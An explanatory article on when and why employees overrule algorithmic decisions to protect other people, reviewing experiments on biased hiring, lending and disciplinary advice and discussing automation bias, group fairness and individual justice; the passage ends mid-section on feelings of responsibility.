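# When employees overrule AI decisions to protect other people

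## What does it mean to overrule an AI decision for someone else's sake?

Public agencies, employers, courts, hospitals and insurers use software to recommend decisions about people, such as whose benefit claim to investigate, whom to invite to interview and whom to release before trial. Many of these organisations have an employee who can accept or reject the recommendation. Researchers in computer science, law and public administration study how employees use that power, and some of their work looks at employees who use it to protect the person affected by the decision. The software ranges from formulas with two or three inputs to large language models, but most of the field evidence concerns statistical risk scores.

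Suppose a benefits officer opens a housing claim flagged for fraud. The software found that the claimant's address did not match a second register, and it recommends stopping the payment and opening an investigation. The officer finds a four-month-old letter in the file in which the claimant reported a move. The register still has the old address, so the officer releases the payment.

The officer here is the *reviewer*, the employee who can accept, question or override the system's output. Stopping the payment would have been an *adverse decision*, one that takes or withholds something from a person, such as a denial, a dismissal or an investigation. Releasing it was an *override*, a human decision that departs from what the automated system recommended or decided. The officer could do this because the agency left some *discretion*, room to decide a case on its particulars instead of by rule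 or score. If the officer acted for the sake of the claimant or other people, rather than for personal gain, the override was also *altruistic oversight*. That term also covers questioning, as when an officer holds the file back and asks a colleague to check the register.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output despite contrary evidence, would have led the officer to ignore the letter. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject the output even when following it would give better results. The literature review in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) attributes this aversion partly to people being more sensitive to an algorithm's errors, and notes that people often reject algorithmic input in medicine, criminal justice and military settings even where it agrees with human decisions. Rejecting a system's output in a morally charged case is therefore weak evidence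 of care for anybody. An officer might also show *selective adherence*, which means following a system's advice mainly when it agrees with one's own beliefs or prejudices, by clearing the flag for claimants who seem respectable and letting it stand for the rest.

A well-meant override can still be a mistake. *Override precision* is the share of overrides in which the system's recommendation was wrong. If the officer clears 40 flags in a year and later checks find that 30 of those claims were honest, the precision is 75%. This figure leaves out the wrong flags that the officer accepted, so someone who overrides only once a year, and does so correctly, scores 100%.

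### Before, at and after the decision

A reviewer can step in before a decision is made, while the system is only giving advice. Criminal sentencing in parts of the United States works this way. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a book chapter on human supervision of such tools, describes the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after citing risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial set of tools for predicting reoffending. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the scores had supported the judge's conclusion without determining it, and added that courts should feel able to disagree with such predictions. Overrides are hard to detect at this stage because nobody knows what the judge would have decided without the score. People can also start treating the advice as a decision. The Opioid Risk Tool, a ten-item questionnaire from 2005,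 was meant to help doctors choose patients for closer observation, but according to the same chapter, clinicians use it to deny or withdraw pain treatment.

At sign-off, the system proposes an outcome and a human decides whether to confirm it. The benefits officer works at this point. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes police officers doing the same in European border control. Software analyses passenger records and returns probabilities, and an officer decides whether a flagged traveller warrants further investigation before entry. Overrides at sign-off are easy to trace because the final outcome differs from the proposed one. But they take more effort than agreeing, because the human has to justify an override and can usually accept the proposal with one click.

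After the decision, the claimant can appeal or complain. By then the payment has stopped, and the claimant usually has to start the process, which affects who gets a review. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* considers the British A-level grades that an algorithm predicted, allegedly with a bias towards wealthier schools. Individual appeals would probably help more of the wealthier students, who are more likely to appeal, and would leave overly generous grades unchanged. The essay distinguishes the complaint "I have been wrongly classified" from the complaint that the algorithm fails systematically. An appeals officer who corrects one housing claim fixes that claimant's misclassification, but the out-of-date register keeps producing flags.

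### Why reviewers override, and why it is hard to know

An officer might release the payment out of concern for the claimant, who would otherwise miss the rent. Corrêa and her co-authors connect human oversight with this kind of empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a failing student, learns that the student is caring for siblings, and extends the deadlines, where a rigid standard would have penalised the student.

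An officer who notices that the system mostly flags renters, who move often, may instead override flags out of concern for equal treatment, and would do so even for a claimant the officer disliked. Another officer may believe that the output is inaccurate, and would be just as ready to correct an error that benefited the claimant. Much of the information that reviewers bring to a case helps them correct inaccurate outputs. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of advisers who used a predictive tool in American colleges, points to the "rich, real-time information" that people in such jobs can use to override a recommendation.

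Employees may also overrule an AI to protect themselves. In the theoretical model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024), workers forecast an uncertain outcome using private information and an algorithm's signal. Low-skill workers would do best to follow the algorithm, but observers judge workers' ability partly by whether they follow it, so low-skill workers sometimes override it to look capable. Concern for reputation can also lead an officer to accept the AI's decision if a supervisor would blame the officer for a missed fraud but never hear about an honest claimant who lost a month's rent.

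Of these motives, only concern for the affected person and concern for equal treatment make an override altruistic. They rarely occur alone. The officer in the example thinks the register is wrong and also wants the claimant to keep the flat, and it would be artificial to call either one the real reason. *Algorithmic nonconformism* is a readiness to oppose a system's suggestion when it raises ethical doubts. A person can have this disposition for years without meeting a case that calls for it, and someone with little of it can still perform a single act of altruistic oversight.

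The agency's records would reveal little about why the officer overrode the flag. A log of the flag, the payment and the time of the decision is consistent with any motive. A reason code helps only a little, because the officer chooses it knowing that a supervisor may read it, and "data out of date" is a safer entry than "claimant seemed desperate". *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges and a tool for predicting reoffending, points out that people can respond to an algorithm by not engaging with it. A judge who resists by never looking at the score leaves no record of an override.

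Researchers have tried asking workers for their reasons. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment with a risk score in child protection, where workers said in conversations that they wanted greater equality. This fits an equal-treatment motive, but the study also offers another explanation for the same workers' decisions, which is that the score may have changed the stereotypes against which they judged a family. That explanation concerns the workers' information more than their purpose. Interviews are also limited because people describe their motives after the event and in a favorable light.

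Transcripts provide evidence from closer to the moment of decision. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates were not overriding a system, but the same method would work for overrides. For each magistrate, the researchers computed the whole set of simple decision trees that fitted the record about equally well, then picked out the rulings that none of the trees predicted. These made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases. The researchers read the hearing transcripts for a sample of them and found that every one came from an error in the data or on a form, charges outside the county that were missing from the dataset, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but no field captured. Such transcripts can show which fact changed a decision, but they are less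 good at showing for whose sake it was made.

Experiments address that question directly by holding the system's accuracy fixed while varying who bears the harm or who can see the decision. For example, if Weitzner's reputational motive explains overrides, employees should override less often when supervisors cannot see who followed the algorithm. The weakness of these experiments is that the claimant is often fictional, so the decision harms no real person.

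### When helping one person costs another

Overruling an AI decision for one person's sake may put another person at risk. In child protection, a worker who overrides a high risk score and closes a referral spares the parents an investigation, which *Better Together?* describes as sometimes intrusive and traumatic, but may leave a child in danger. The child may also benefit from avoiding the investigation, since the child would have to live through it too. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which examined a statistical risk score in child welfare, adds that an agency should protect children without overburdening one part of the population with interventions that may do unintended harm.

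When a magistrate releases a defendant despite a high risk score, the person helped is in the courtroom, while anyone who might be harmed is still unknown. In a queue, the person who loses out is already waiting but isn't in the room. Hospitals rank patients for liver transplants by a score called MELD, and *Supervising Automated Decisions* cites a finding that women face a 19% higher risk of dying on the waiting list than men with the same score. On that evidence, a doctor who moves a woman up to correct for this acts fairly, but another patient waits longer. The benefits officer faces a milder version of this problem each time reviewing one file carefully keeps the next applicant waiting.

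Employees' concern for the people affected probably favours whoever is in front of them. *Supervising Automated Decisions* proposes a test that does not depend on who is present. Under this test, a policy that burdens some people for the benefit of others needs a justified aim and criteria rationally related to that aim, and wherever possible it should let people avoid the burden by choosing appropriately. The Opioid Risk Tool does poorly on this test because it adds points if a female patient was sexually abused before adolescence, which no patient chooses. A doctor who overrides such a score has a reason that holds up even though doctors must also prevent addiction. Many overrides have no reason as strong, and researchers who count an override as protective should state whom it protected.

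### Equal treatment and individual justice

The evidence on overrides uses two ideas of fairness, and a reviewer can serve one while damaging the other.

Group fairness compares what happens to different groups. Its simplest form, statistical parity, requires that the same proportion of each group receive a given outcome. Other measures compare error rates. Suppose the benefits agency receives 1,000 honest claims from homeowners and 1,000 from renters, and the software flags 20 of the homeowners' claims and 60 of the renters'. The false positive rate is 2% for homeowners and 6% for renters. This gap is a *disparity*, a difference between groups in how often they receive a given decision or suffer a given error. A third kind of measure, calibration, requires that a score correspond to the same actual risk in every group. The MELD score apparently does not meet this requirement for women and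 men.

The outcome depends on the officers' decisions as well as the software's. If officers clear 5 of the homeowners' flags and 45 of the renters', 15 honest people in each group still face an investigation, and the disparity disappears. If they clear 15 in each group, the disparity grows from 3:1 to 9:1. Narayanan (2025), in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, argues more broadly that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, and that one has to examine the organisation around it.

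*Individual justice* is the idea that each case deserves judgment on its own facts, including facts that no general rule or model accounts for. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, has given the fullest argument that this is what a human reviewer is for. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, starts from a measure that computer scientists call individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purposes of the task should get similar outcomes. Binns argues that this measure contradicts individual justice, despite the similar name. Once a developer has chosen the features and trained the model, everyone with the same features gets the same result, based on what happened to earlier people who shared them. Adding features only makes the groups of people treated alike smaller. Individual justice requires considering information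 that the model leaves out and reasoning in ways that it cannot, for instance about mitigating circumstances. A human in the loop may be able to do both. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, makes the stronger claim that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

Some evidence suggests that people subject to AI decisions feel the same lack. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people perceive algorithmic decisions, which found worries about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. These are perceptions, and a decision that feels dignified can still be wrong.

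Humans may not avoid generalising either. *Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that an individualised decision can draw on what is known about other people, as long as it also considers the relevant facts about the person concerned. A doctor who ventilates an old but healthy patient reasons from traits that the patient shares with many others. The chapter also gives reason to doubt that people use the extra facts well. In a 1943 study, the psychologist Sarbin compared college counsellors with a formula that predicted the grades of 162 first-year students from their school rank and one aptitude test. The counsellors also had interviews and many more tests, but the formula did slightly better. The counsellors had relied too heavily on the same two measures and used the other information unsystematically.

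That result counts against human reviewers as forecasters. Whether it also counts against individual justice depends on whether being treated as an individual has value apart from accuracy. Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that it does, and that predictive tools in criminal justice infringe a right to be treated as an individual, which making them fairer or more accurate would not fix.

The more damaging objection is that discretion treats like cases differently. When Manchanda and her colleagues matched similar bail cases in Harris County, magistrates reached the same outcome as in their own earlier cases 76% of the time. Different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which the researchers call close to random guessing. Some of the cases were surely less alike than they looked in the data, since the hearing records often contained details the data left out. But hidden details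 should lower both figures, so the gap of about 21 points suggests that the outcome depended heavily on which magistrate heard the case, even though lenient and strict magistrates alike considered the particulars.

Binns accepts much of this. In the 2022 article, Binns treats how individual justice, consistency and non-discrimination fit together as an unsolved problem, and warns that uneven use of human judgment creates its own inequities. Binns (2020) asks in the abstract of an Oxford seminar, *Human judgements in AI loops*, how to avoid "granting human discretion to the privileged and condemning the powerless to automated decisions". Discretion can also widen disparities between groups when reviewers are lenient towards some and strict with others.

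The two ideas can be reconciled in the housing claim. If a letter reporting a move is a good reason to clear this flag, it is a good reason to clear every flag where there is such a letter, and the agency can correct the register. The agency can't make a similar correction for the claimant who missed a deadline while nursing a dying parent. An officer who makes an exception in that case relies on a fact that the next officer may never ask about.

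## Do people correct AI recommendations that are unfair to others?

In three experiments published between 2022 and 2025, researchers deliberately gave people unfair advice about hiring, lending and workplace discipline and counted how often they rejected it. The unfair advice influenced participants' decisions in all three. However, participants in one experiment disregarded much of what the system recommended, and in another some of the advice was better than the participants' own judgment.

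### A fair and an unfair system in Italy and Germany

The largest of the three studies comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the summer of 2023 for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one applicant from each pair to hire or lend to.

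The applicants came from a group of 528 members of the public who had done two tasks a few months earlier. As would-be employees, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As would-be borrowers, they decided how much they would repay if a banker lent them 100 points and an investment turned these into 300. The professionals earned money by choosing well. A recruiter received four points for each correct sum by one of the people they hired, minus a wage of 100 points (about €4.30), which went to that person. Hiring someone who solved 61 sums, the average, earned the recruiter 144 points. A banker received whatever one of the chosen borrowers had decided to repay, which was 108 points on average. Applicants received money only if a professional selected them, so a biased choice cost someone a small amount of real money.

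The team produced the advice by training random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the applicants' results. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an "interview score" from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The team had first tried to protect both characteristics by reweighting the training data, but could not get satisfactory results for the two at once, so it left them out. Leaving them out lowered the hiring model's accuracy from 91% to 85%. Both figures may be too high, since the team did not check the models on a separate set of applicants.

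The researchers assigned 460 participants to decide without a system, 474 to use the fair one and 477 to use the generic one. Everyone first stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they favoured. The two groups with a system then saw a grade in plus and minus signs for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. For example, a woman could have two minuses next to "Female" while the man beside her had two pluses next to "Male". The researchers also told participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate and that relying on the fair one would not, which is a clearer warning than most employees get.

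Participants who had read the warning relied on their system as much as those who had read that theirs was fair. Participants without a system favoured women, those with the fair system favoured neither gender, and those with the generic system favoured men. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, but its effect on gender is clearer because participants without a system already leaned towards Germans.

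### How advice that people ignored changed their choices

The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), reports that participants followed the grades only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a summary from within the Joint Research Centre, says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". It seems odd that advice with so little influence could turn a preference for women into a preference for men.

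Part of the explanation is that changing a few decisions can reverse the overall result. Suppose people make 1,000 choices between a man and a woman with similar profiles, and without advice they choose the woman 520 times. If the generic system switches 50 of those choices to the man, the woman is chosen 470 times, and a gap of 40 in favour of women becomes a gap of 60 in favour of men. The participants' own tastes and mistakes varied and partly cancelled out, while the system's grades for gender always favoured men.

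Recruiters can overrule a recommendation and still be influenced by the system's advice. When Gaudeul and colleagues controlled for the applicants' characteristics, a better grade still made selection more likely, so the grades had an influence of their own. A recruiter may reject the recommended man because the woman did better in the interview, and still let the minuses next to "Female" affect the next close choice. The experiment cannot show what any one person was thinking, but this would explain why low agreement and biased outcomes appeared together. High agreement can overstate the system's influence, since a recruiter might have chosen the same man without advice. Only a comparison with people who had no advice separates influence from agreement. An employer who had only the override log would see reviewers going against clear recommendations nearly half the time, and might well conclude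 that human oversight was working, even though the outcomes were biased.

Participants' own preferences also mattered. Those who said they preferred men or Germans chose them more often, and both nationalities tended to favour their own. These preferences influenced choices about as much with either system as with none. The results therefore did not support another worry the team tested, that a fair system might make a prejudiced recruiter's discrimination more precise. For example, a recruiter might hire a woman only if she seems at least two points better than the man. She is really one point better, but the recruiter's unaided guess puts her three points ahead, so she gets the job. An accurate system would show that her lead is only one point, and the recruiter would hire the man.

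Thirteen participants later gave interviews or joined small workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They were happy for AI to analyse data, less happy for it to guide decisions, and least happy for it to judge soft qualities such as how an interview went. They also wanted to know how earlier decisions had turned out and asked for guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals "often" put company interests first, but thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are. The experiment's payments created a similar conflict. Most participants would have earned more by following either system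 than they did by deciding for themselves, so someone who rejected the generic system's advice for the sake of a woman could expect to earn less.

### Over-strict advice about employees

In *Fired by an algorithm*, Bartosiak and Modlinski (2022) tested whether people would protect an employee from a harsh recommendation. Their usable sample was 76 final-year students of human resources management at a European university, who had each completed six months of an apprenticeship. The students read five short cases about fictitious employees and chose a penalty for each on a scale from 0 to 4: no consequence, verbal counselling, a written warning, suspension with an improvement plan, or dismissal. The researchers had chosen the five cases on which six HR professionals agreed most.

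Some students decided alone, while others saw recommendations that supposedly came from an algorithm trained on more than 1,000 real disciplinary cases. The students who saw recommendations believed they were testing software for a real company. In fact, the researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made four of the five harsher than the experts' penalties.

| Case | Experts | "Algorithm" | Students without advice (mean) | Students with advice (mean) |
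|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes late, first time | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 20 minutes late, second time in three months | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 1.55 |
| Theft of $150, confirmed | 4 | 4 | 3.29 | 3.90 |
| Racist conduct, confirmed | 3 | 4 | 3.02 | 3.74 |
| Sexual harassment, accused but not confirmed | 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 3.03 |

Students with advice were significantly harsher in every case, and Bartosiak and Modlinski conclude that people may accept recommendations that harm employees. Their table supports this less than it seems to. In the theft case, the algorithm recommended exactly what the experts had chosen, and the advice brought students closer to it. The harassment case produced by far the largest effect in the study, but students without advice gave the accused man almost no penalty, while the average with advice was nearly identical to the experts' penalty. The evidence that students followed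 harmful advice is therefore limited to the other three cases, where the advice raised the average penalty by 0.37, 0.57 and 0.72 of a step.

The average in that case was 3.03, but the median student with advice chose 4, so at least half of the students with advice would have dismissed a man over an accusation that was still under investigation. The typical student was three steps below the experts without advice and one step above them with it. Whether this shift counts as harm depends on how much one trusts the six professionals who thought an unproven accusation deserved suspension. A reviewer worried about the accused would side with the students who had no advice, while one worried about the person who complained might side with the experts.

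Students did resist one recommendation. For the employee who was late a second time, the algorithm proposed suspension, two steps harsher than the experts' penalty. The advice moved the students' average penalty only about 28% of the way from what unadvised students chose to what the algorithm proposed, compared with 70% or more in each of the other cases. The median penalty remained verbal counselling. The students may have felt sorry for the employee or simply found the recommendation absurd.

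Differences between the two versions of the app may explain some of the overall effect. The version with advice addressed students in the first person, as if in conversation, and students who rejected a recommendation had to enter their own penalty. The version without advice was neutral. Students with advice also spent less time on the five cases, an average of 104 seconds compared with 133. The article states that 45 students had advice and 31 did not, but these numbers appear to be swapped. The ranks of 76 people must add up to 2,926, and the reported mean ranks give that total only if 31 had advice and 45 did not. This does not affect the mean penalties in the table.

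Bartosiak and Modlinski introduced the term "algorithmic nonconformism" for an attitude they think companies should look for in the people who supervise such systems. Their experiment did not measure this attitude, and they leave open who has it and whether anyone can learn it. Measuring it would require comparing each person's decisions across several cases. A nonconformist would accept dismissal for the confirmed theft but refuse suspension for the lateness, whereas someone with a general aversion to algorithms would reject both. The published averages do not show how many students followed either pattern.

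### Racially biased advice on résumés

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a newer study of language models, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States, recruited through an online research platform, to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half high-status and half low-status. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified; two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signalled their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants who avoided him had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group had the majority.

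Each participant completed one round without advice, then three rounds with simulated AI advice, in random order. In the neutral round, the advice recommended one candidate from each group. In the severely biased round, it recommended only white candidates or only candidates from the other group. For the moderately biased round, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés and found that white candidates ranked higher about three-quarters of the time. They used those rates for some participants and reversed them for others.

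| Advice | White majority, high-status jobs | White majority, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours other candidates | 9% | 14% |

People sided with severely biased advice 85% to 91% of the time. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the rates in the advice. These estimates come from 1,526 rounds. The researchers had excluded 345 rounds in which someone picked the unqualified man and another 429 because of an error in the recommendation rates.

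The high agreement is less surprising given what participants could see. If four candidates are equally good and the system recommends two of them, the résumés give no reason not to accept both. The unfairness lies in the pattern across many rounds, and each participant saw each kind of advice once. So Wilson and colleagues provide strong evidence that reviewers who aren't looking for bias easily let it through, but weaker evidence about what reviewers do after they notice it. The Joint Research Centre's result is better evidence for the latter, because its participants knew about the bias.

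Some of Wilson's participants may have noticed the bias. In one condition, severe bias matched common American stereotypes, with white men recommended for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones. Participants who said the recommendations were "not important" to them shifted their choices by only about 4 percentage points in this condition. When the bias was reversed, participants who gave the same answer shifted by about 49 points. The paper suggests that people resist the biases they recognise. For the high-status jobs, another possibility is that some participants were glad to see the AI favour candidates who usually lose out, which would itself be a fairness concern. This analysis was exploratory and is not conclusive.

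Half the participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures when two categories, such as a racial group and high status, share a keyboard key. A faster response suggests the person associates the two more strongly. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), bias "dropped 13%" among those who took the test first.

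The paper supports a weaker claim. When people took the test first, their preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs was about 13% higher, and their preference for Asian candidates for low-status jobs was lower by a similar amount. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with job status, but no comparison between individual conditions was significant, and the paper describes the differences as trends. The estimates also combine rounds with biased advice, neutral advice and no advice, so it is uncertain whether the test helped people resist the system or only made them think about stereotypes in general. People's test scores did not predict their choices, which fits the second explanation, and any reminder about stereotypes might have had the same effect.

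### Automation bias or algorithm aversion?

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants in the résumé experiment appear to have shown automation bias instead, although neither label fits as well as it first seems to.

The Joint Research Centre infers aversion to algorithms from the fact that people lost money by rejecting the systems' advice. By that standard, a recruiter who rejected the generic system's advice because it marked a woman down for her gender would count as averse to algorithms, and this altruistic oversight would count as a mistake. Probably few participants had this reason, since they did not reject the generic system more often than the fair one.

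The clearest examples of automation bias are in Bartosiak and Modlinski's table. For the repeated lateness and the racist conduct, students without advice matched the experts almost exactly (0.98 against 1, and 3.02 against 3), while students with advice had the same facts and did worse. The résumé experiment is not a clear case, because the résumés contained no evidence against the advice.

The experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute the gap between 55% and 90% to any one difference. The recruiters and bankers had first written down their own preferences, and they assessed applicants who differed in ways they cared about. The résumé screeners chose among four equal candidates under a time limit, with no money at stake. None of the experiments varied one of these conditions while keeping the rest constant.

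### What these settings leave out

The Joint Research Centre's study came closest to using real applicants, but its participants saw each person as six characteristics in a table, with a few euros at stake. The employees in Bartosiak and Modlinski's study were fictitious, and a language model wrote the résumés in the American study. No participant in the three studies could phone an applicant or find an old letter in a file. The designs therefore excluded the kind of fact that individual justice depends on, which is one of the main reasons an employee might overrule a system.

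Participants also worked alone. A recruiter in a company can ask a colleague whether a recommendation looks odd, and has a manager who may object to an override. The 13 interviews suggest that the employer's wishes would strongly influence the decision, but the experiment included no employer.

The sessions were also short, with 12 pairs, five cases or four rounds. Someone who uses the same tool for a year might notice that it rarely recommends women, or might stop checking it. During the task, participants never learned how their choices had turned out, and no rejected applicant could complain, appeal or sue.

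In an essay for the Brookings Institution, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the résumé researchers argue that requiring a human in the loop is not enough to deal with biased advice. Their results justify that concern for quick screening by people recruited online. We don't know whether experienced recruiters would do better, and the researchers' paper calls for studies of them. Aylin Caliskan, its senior author, said in the university's account that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy. Kaya and Bogers (2026), one of whom works for the Danish recruitment company Jobindex, also say that few empirical studies compare the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions. In consumer lending, *Crediting humans* (2025) finds a similar lack of evidence about the actual conditions in which people review automated decisions.

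## What makes an employee more or less willing to step in?

To release the flagged housing payment, the benefits officer had to notice the letter in the file, judge that stopping the payment would be unfair, and feel responsible for preventing it. The officer also had to be willing to put up with perhaps half an hour of extra work and an awkward conversation with a supervisor. An officer who misses any of these steps approves the system's recommendation.

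Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time and outside real workplaces, and they have learned least about noticing. In the résumé experiment, people let biased advice through when the bias showed only across many recommendations. In experiments on the later steps, participants usually don't have to notice the unfairness, because the researchers tell them about it or treat them unfairly. Employees often have to discover it themselves, so they probably react less often than participants do.

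### Judging the decision unfair

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested whether people object less to discrimination when it comes from an algorithm. They based their scenario on a résumé-scoring algorithm that Amazon had abandoned. In the main experiment, 770 Americans read about a fictional company where an audit had found that almost no women became software engineers, because the first stage of hiring gave women fewer stars than men. Some participants read that an HR specialist awarded the stars, others that a self-learning algorithm did. Participants rated their anger, outrage and disgust from 0 to 100, and the average was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. Psychologists usually consider a difference of this size small to medium (Cohen's d = 0.42).

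The researchers attribute the gap to motive. Participants thought the HR specialist was more prejudiced against women than the algorithm, and once the analysis accounted for this, their outrage no longer depended on which of the two had awarded the stars. A further experiment with 783 people varied the motive directly. Some read that the algorithm's programmers worked for a company known for its hostility to women, others that the company was run by women and paid everyone equally. People were about as outraged by the algorithm from the sexist company (an average of 5.83 out of 7) as by a human HR specialist (5.85), and less outraged by the algorithm from the company run by women (4.96). The researchers acknowledge that some of the outrage may have been anger at the sexist company itself.

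The evidence for a difference between human and algorithm is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. In both of these experiments, the team found no significant difference among the first few hundred participants and found one only after recruiting more. They registered the additions in advance, and the results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Five replications found effects from 0.26 to 0.80. The lowest is probably the best estimate because it comes from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population.

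Technical knowledge did not make people more alert. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, the gap was widest for those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI and absent for those who knew least. When Bigman and colleagues made an algorithm seem more human by describing it as having tastes and opinions, participants considered it more prejudiced but were no more outraged. This result matters for newer systems that employees talk to in ordinary language, although the experiment did not include one.

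Outrage at the company followed a different pattern. Before they heard about any discrimination, 458 participants were more annoyed with a company that screened applicants by algorithm than with one that used an HR specialist. Learning about the discrimination raised their outrage less at the company using the algorithm, and outrage at the two companies ended up similar, at 65 and 60 out of 100. An employee might therefore feel little anger at a biased score and still resent the employer for using it.

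All of these are attitudes. The participants could not help the women in the story, and even the least outraged groups scored around the middle of the scale or above. One experiment asked 225 men whether the company was legally liable, which is closer to a decision. They rated its liability at 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had discriminated and 67 when a person had. But the question was about intentional discrimination, so someone who thinks software has no intentions could reasonably give a lower rating.

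In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) studied how people judge decisions made about them. In most of the six experiments (2,794 participants in total), people imagined a dispute with a colleague over credit for a project, or an accident they had caused while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. Either an HR manager or an AI system decided what happened to them. Participants found the two about equally fair when the decision favoured them, but found the AI fairer when it went against them, by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale among 177 students in Asia and by 0.53 points among 421 American adults. People who thought the decision-maker fair were also more willing to accept the result.

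In one of these experiments, 218 students did a real task, clicking on dots as they appeared on a screen. They were told that either an AI or a research assistant had assessed their practice round, and then they all had to do five more rounds. Students considered the AI less emotional and therefore fairer, and those who perceived more fairness scored higher in the final round. But they were working for themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether they would defend another student.

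In the last experiment, all 1,092 participants learned that they would receive no bonus. Some of those with an AI decision-maker also read that AI can learn to copy managers' biases. In an article for managers, Chao and Choi say that after such reminders people reacted the same way to AI and human decisions. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The reported figures show each group's distance from the average of all three groups. Participants rated the AI's fairness 0.14 points above that average without the reminder and 0.01 above it with the reminder, which puts the HR manager about 0.15 below. The reminder removed a little under half of the AI's lead over the manager, and Choi and Chao report no significant difference between the AI with and without it. Telling employees about AI bias may well help, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

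Chao and Choi also write that people are "far less inclined to question or appeal" an AI's decision, but their participants rated how acceptable a decision was and had no way to appeal. Newer evidence about pay points in the same direction. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people completed repeated tasks under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but the workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer, apparently because its evaluations upset them less. If benefit claimants and job applicants react the same way, they will complain less about AI decisions, and reviewers will lose one of the main ways they learn that something is wrong.

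### Reacting on someone else's behalf

An employee who overrides a decision about a stranger has usually lost nothing from that decision. Deonance theory, which Robert Folger proposed in 2001, is an attempt to explain why the employee would still care. According to the theory, people judge whether an action respects or violates a norm of fairness even when it does not affect them. When they see a violation, they feel anger, contempt or disgust towards the person responsible, and these emotions push them to punish that person or put things right. They may do this spontaneously and for its own sake. When they see someone uphold a norm, they feel gratitude or admiration and want to support that person.

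The theory predicts that ordinary employees will sometimes overrule AI decisions to protect other people without expecting a reward. But the reaction depends on having somebody to blame, and Bigman's experiments suggest that people find it harder to blame someone when software makes the decision.

A company's choice of software can make people angry at it. In *Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026), 113 people in the United Kingdom read about a company adjusting its hiring AI. One setting identified good CVs very accurately but favoured men over equally skilled women. The other was less accurate but gave both an equal chance. People who read that the company had chosen the accurate, biased setting felt more anger, contempt and disgust (2.58 against 1.74 on a seven-point scale, a standardised difference of 0.60). Those who read that it had chosen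 the fair setting felt more gratitude and moral admiration (2.32 against 1.73, a standardised difference of 0.49). People who condemned the company more strongly were also more willing to speak badly of it.

The emotions were mild, with every average below 3 out of 7, and participants risked nothing by criticising a fictional company. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues also found that approval of a fair algorithm depended on how much accuracy it sacrificed. Still, people were reacting to a choice made by humans, as they were in the result about sexist programmers. The benefits officer might likewise feel more indignant about a manager who decided to flag every address mismatch than about "the system". Nobody seems to have tested this on reviewers, but researchers could easily do so by telling some of them who had set the threshold and why.

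### Feeling responsible

People may judge a decision unfair and still think dealing with it is somebody else's job. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) examined a related question, whether unfair treatment by an AI makes people less willing to act against wrongdoing by humans. Participants played two games. In the first, an AI or a human treated them unfairly when dividing money or, in the last experiment, allocating time. In the second, they met a different human player who had acted selfishly and could give up some of their own reward to punish that player.

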